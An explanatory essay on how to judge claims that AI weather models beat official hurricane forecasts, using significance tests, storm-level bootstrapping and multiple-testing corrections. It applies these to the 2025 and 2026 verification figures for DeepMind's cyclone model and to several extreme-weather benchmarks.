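$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}},$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ forecasts apart, and $h$ is the lead time counted in forecast steps. In a long series, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. WeatherBench 2 has 732 forecasts that start 12 hours apart, so $h$ is 10 for a five-day forecast. If the correlation falls evenly from 1 to 0 over those ten steps, the sum in brackets is ten times $\gamma_0$, and the year contains about 73 independent cases.

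The test suits a long, unbroken series like that one. Hurricane forecasts come in short runs with gaps between them, and for these a block bootstrap with whole storms as the blocks is easier to defend:

1. Calculate the difference between the two models' errors for every forecast that both made, and group the differences by storm.
2. Draw storms at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some storms will appear twice or more and others not at all.
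3. Average the differences over all forecasts of the storms drawn.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose one model leads another by 40, 25, 10, −5 and −20 nautical miles in five storms, with ten forecasts per storm and the same lead in all ten. The average lead is 10 nautical miles. If an evaluator treats the 50 forecasts as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16, and the lead looks secure. Resampling whole storms gives an interval from −8 to 28, so either model could be the better one. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because a bootstrap from so few storms tends to understate the uncertainty.

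Testing many combinations of lead time, variable and region also raises the chance of a false positive. A comparison at eight lead times, for track and intensity, in two ocean basins involves 32 tests. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 81%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

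Both corrections can be too cautious for hurricane scores, because a model that does well at 48 hours usually does well at 60. Choosing one lead time and one measure before the season starts avoids most of the problem.

### The official scores for 2025

Cangialosi and Martinez's report is the most careful season-long comparison of a learned hurricane model with its competitors. They score every model and the official forecast on identical cases and hold them all to the same deadline. For example, the 12 UTC run of GFS finishes about an hour after the Center releases its 12 UTC forecast, so they use the 06 UTC run instead and shift it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and intensity at 12 UTC.

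The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. HCCA, the weighted consensus, is also designed to remove the biases of the models it combines.

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | Official | DeepMind | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 |
| Atlantic, 96 hours | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 |
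| Atlantic, 120 hours | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 157 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 116 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 87 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 66 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 49 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

DeepMind's model was clearly ahead of the official forecast in the Atlantic for the first three days but 3% behind at five days. In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, the two were about equal on the first day, and DeepMind's model was 22% better at five days. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranked DeepMind's model first for Atlantic track in 2025, the official forecast second and HCCA third. That ranking is fair for most lead times, but HCCA had the lowest five-day error of any forecast in the Center's Atlantic comparison.

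The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic come from at most 11 named storms, because DeepMind's model was not yet available for the first two of the season's 13. If the forecasts were divided evenly among 11 storms, with a correlation of 0.5 within each, they would count as about 19 independent cases. The true number is probably lower, since short-lived storms have no five-day forecasts to score. Even with the illustration's spread of 40 nautical miles, which is probably too small at five days, chance alone would shift the average over 11 storms by about 12 nautical miles. The official forecast's lead of 4.6 nautical miles is well within that range.

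In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model led by 14.9 nautical miles at 72 hours, which is only slightly larger than that chance variation. Its wins at 24, 48 and 72 hours come from the same storms, so they add less support than wins from separate storms would. The eastern Pacific is better confirmation because it had different storms and DeepMind's model led there too from 36 hours onwards. The report gives average errors without confidence intervals, and a bootstrap over whole storms would show how uncertain each lead is.

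The official forecast was also not independent of the learned models. In 2025 the Center's forecasters used these models in live operations for the first time, so when DeepMind's model did well, some of its information may have reached the official forecast. That would have narrowed the gap between the two.

DeepMind's model had no clear advantage over the official forecast for intensity. In the Atlantic, its average error was within about one knot of the official forecast's at every lead time up to four days, and 1.5 knots larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. At three days, its average error was 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for DeepMind's model.

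An average over all forecasts can still hide the most dangerous cases. About 10% of the Center's Atlantic forecasts in 2025 involved rapid intensification, an increase in maximum wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher critical success index for these events than the live models Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with.

The ranking for one storm could differ from the ranking for the season. In NOAA slides on Hurricane Melissa, DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat the official track forecast and clearly beat every other individual model. The official five-day error for Melissa was about half the recent average. Official errors were much larger for Imelda and Fernand. Yet The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* describes Fernand as pretty well forecast, because the National Hurricane Center had warned early that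 it might form.

### The 2026 season

In a comparison by James Franklin, the Center's former branch chief, DeepMind's model again had the lowest track errors among the publicly available models through 6 September 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that it beat the official forecast on track by up to 30% at five days. For intensity, it was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was more accurate than both.

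A lead of 30% is large enough that a small sample can provide some evidence of it. If the official five-day error was about 112 nautical miles, as in the eastern Pacific in 2025, the error of DeepMind's model was about 34 nautical miles smaller. By the formula above, detecting that lead takes 11 storms if the spread is 40 nautical miles and 44 if it is 80.

But Franklin's figures pool the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and they include no Atlantic hurricanes because they stop at 6 September. The Atlantic had ten named storms in the whole season, and only Isaias became a hurricane, in October. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports from NOAA's totals that the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes. DeepMind's model had already done best there at long range in 2025, so its lead in 2026 does not show whether it can beat the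 official forecast in the Atlantic five days ahead.

Two good seasons are also not two tests of one fixed model, because DeepMind updated the underlying model between them. It also went from running 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 to running up to 1,000 in 2026. The record supports the system as DeepMind maintains it, which is what a forecaster needs to know, but it is weaker evidence about any single version.

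According to Lowry, by mid-October, after Isaias, DeepMind's model still outperformed the official track forecast across all storms in both oceans. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) gave preliminary results near the end of the 2025 season, and the full report followed on 30 March 2026. On the same schedule, the final figures for 2026 would appear in spring 2027.

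DeepMind's model led on track but not on intensity, both for Isaias and over the season. Both physics-based ensembles did far worse than DeepMind's model on Isaias, which was less typical. In the Atlantic in 2025, GFS had an average five-day track error of 362 nautical miles, but the European Centre's physics-based model had 174.5, almost the same as DeepMind's 173.1. The comparison is loose because those figures are for single forecasts and the Isaias scores were for ensembles. Still, someone who knew only about Isaias would expect a much larger gap between the European model and DeepMind's than the 2025 season showed.

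A case study limited to track would also have missed a serious fault in the European Centre's learned model. Its ensemble came second to DeepMind's for the track of Isaias. In 2025 the model's track forecasts had been about as good as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology because it made storms far too weak. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a statistical correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that hurricane forecasters mainly use. Storms from a later season would be a stronger test, because the 2025 storms exposed the fault in the first place.

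Average track error also leaves out consistency. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than any competitor, but its early forecasts shifted far more from one to the next than the official ones did. An official who has to order an evacuation may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that changes gradually. Cangialosi and colleagues measured consistency separately and found that in 2023–2025 the Center's four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts were more consistent than those of HCCA and the main global models.

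### DeepMind's own evaluation

DeepMind's paper on its hurricane model, which Google lists as *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*, appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. DeepMind trained the model on global weather data together with records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model provided more than a day of extra lead time over other leading models at similar accuracy. Its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were about as accurate as an earlier model's two-day forecasts.

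The Center's figures for 2025 are a live check on the claim about track. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had a three-day error of 66.5 nautical miles, and the European physics-based model had a two-day error of 65.2, so the gain was almost exactly one day. At five days there was practically no gain. In the eastern Pacific, interpolating between lead times gives a gain of about 34 hours at five days. A day is a reasonable average for the improvement over a good physics-based model, but the improvement varies a lot with basin and lead time.

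The same calculation against the official forecast gives a gain of about 9 hours at three days in the Atlantic and about 15 hours in the eastern Pacific. These smaller gains are more relevant to an agency that already has human forecasters and a consensus forecast.

DeepMind's lead over single physics-based runs may also come partly from averaging, because the Center scores the mean of DeepMind's ensemble. In the Atlantic in 2025, the five-day track error was 362 nautical miles for the single GFS forecast but 192 for the GFS ensemble mean. At three days, the GFS ensemble mean had an error of 100.4 nautical miles, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind, so averaging cannot explain the whole lead.

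HCCA and DeepMind's model can complement each other. Adding the learned model to a weighted consensus substantially improves the consensus, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in the newsletter post *WeatherNext*.

The people who evaluate the model partly overlap with those who built it. The paper's co-authors include Cangialosi and Martinez, who led the Center's 2025 report; Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures; and Wallace Hogsett, whose company ranked the models for Isaias. This overlap is unsurprising because DeepMind developed the model with the Center's help. Calculating track errors takes little judgement once the forecasts and the storm's path are public, but it would still be useful for a group with no part in the paper to repeat the comparison.

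### Larger catalogues of events

Researchers can collect more storms by covering several years or the whole world. Extreme Weather Bench (McGovern and colleagues) includes 98 tropical cyclones that made landfall between 2020 and 2024. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) uses the world's tropical cyclones of 2023. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 820 events from 2022 to 2025, including 125 cyclones. The table compares these with a much smaller test in *GPTCast* (Franch, Tomasi and colleagues, 2024), a model for rain nowcasting in northern Italy.

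| Test | How the cases were chosen | Cases | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGovern and colleagues | Disaster databases, news, literature and experts' suggestions | 98 landfalling cyclones, plus other hazards | Place, time, pressure and wind at landfall |
| Gomez and colleagues | All recorded cyclones in one year | The 2023 season worldwide | Track, intensity, rapid intensification |
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed thresholds and a landfall rule | 314 heat, 106 cold, 275 rain and 125 cyclone events | 25 measures of physical structure |
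| Franch and colleagues | "Most relevant" events in weather reports | 10 sequences of 12 hours | Rain up to two hours ahead |

McGovern and colleagues drew on lists of costly disasters, news reports and Wikipedia, so their catalogue is more likely to include famous storms. Across the catalogue, learned models mostly beat HRES for pressure at landfall in the Western Hemisphere, but in the Eastern Hemisphere their wind errors were larger. Neither kind of model was consistently better at predicting where and when storms made landfall. The better model in the illustration would have about a 70% chance of showing a significant lead across all 98 storms, but that chance is considerably lower if the storms are split by hemisphere.

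The catalogue includes marginal events for heat, freezes and severe thunderstorms. The thunderstorm events were useful because they showed that learned models generally forecast too much severe weather on marginal days, even though they beat HRES on both the critical success index and the false alarm ratio on outbreak days. The catalogue has no marginal events for cyclones, so it provides no similar check on whether a model forecasts too many landfalls.

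Gomez and colleagues score forecasts up to five days ahead for every storm in the international archive of cyclone tracks, regardless of its strength, its fame or whether it reached land. DeepMind's cyclone model had the lowest track errors at most lead times. Most global models forecast intensity worse than simple baselines for the first few days. DeepMind's model and a statistically corrected Pangu-Weather did much better, although the corrected Pangu-Weather had the advantage of starting from ERA5.

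Gomez and colleagues deliberately average each model's error over only the cases in which it produced a matching cyclone, whereas the Hurricane Center scores all models on the same storms. Among the weather models, only AIFS produced a match in more than half of all cases. They argue that a common set would shrink to the cases the most restrictive model could forecast. This is a real difficulty when comparing many models, but scoring them on different cases can seriously distort the comparison. Suppose two models both have track errors of 60 nautical miles for strong storms and 100 for weak ones, and half the cases are strong storms. If one model forecasts every storm, its average error is 80 nautical miles. If the other misses three-quarters of the weak storms, its average is 68, so it looks 15% better although it is less useful.

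The example is realistic in one respect, since the Center's own track errors are larger for weak storms. TCBench reports each model's coverage beside its errors, so readers can see that the samples differ. Comparing the models two at a time, on the cases that both forecast, would remove most of the problem without limiting every comparison to the cases that all the models forecast.

Wang and colleagues chose their events and forecast times by fixed rules before looking at any model's output. For example, a heat event requires heat stress above the local 95th percentile over a large enough area for at least three days. This prevents anyone from choosing cases that suit a model, but it does not remove the forecaster's dilemma, because the rules still select cases by what happened and the catalogue has no near misses.

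Their scores measure something different from track or temperature error. For a cyclone, they measure how closely features such as the winds around the centre and the warmth of the core match those in ERA5 once the two storm centres are lined up. Two forecasts of one cyclone, Meari, differed by no more than 10% in each of 15 ordinary error measures, but their overall physics scores were 9.5 points apart on a scale of 100. Microsoft's Aurora was best for the circulation near the centre and GraphCast for the warm core. Using ERA5 as the truth probably favours the learned models over GFS, the only physics-based model in the comparison.

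This benchmark also has fewer independent cases than forecasts. Its 125 cyclones supply 1,452 forecasts, with up to 20 for the same storm and target time. If forecasts within each storm had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 230 independent cases. That is still a far better basis for a ranking than a single hurricane season.

At the other extreme, Franch and colleagues tested their nowcasting model on ten 12-hour sequences from 2019 and 2020. These contain about 1,450 radar images but only ten weather events. A sign test, which counts how many events each model wins, has little power with so few events. If two models are equally good, one of them will win at least eight of the ten events 11% of the time, so a significant result at the 5% level requires at least nine wins. A model that truly wins 70% of events would reach nine only 15% of the time.

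Franch and colleagues report better results than the best ensemble methods that forecast by moving existing rain. A large and consistent margin could make that convincing even with ten events, but well-known storms don't show how the model performs in ordinary rain. The researchers had already set aside 21,871 images from days with extreme weather to test how well the model compresses radar data. Forecasting all of those days would have provided more events without new observations.
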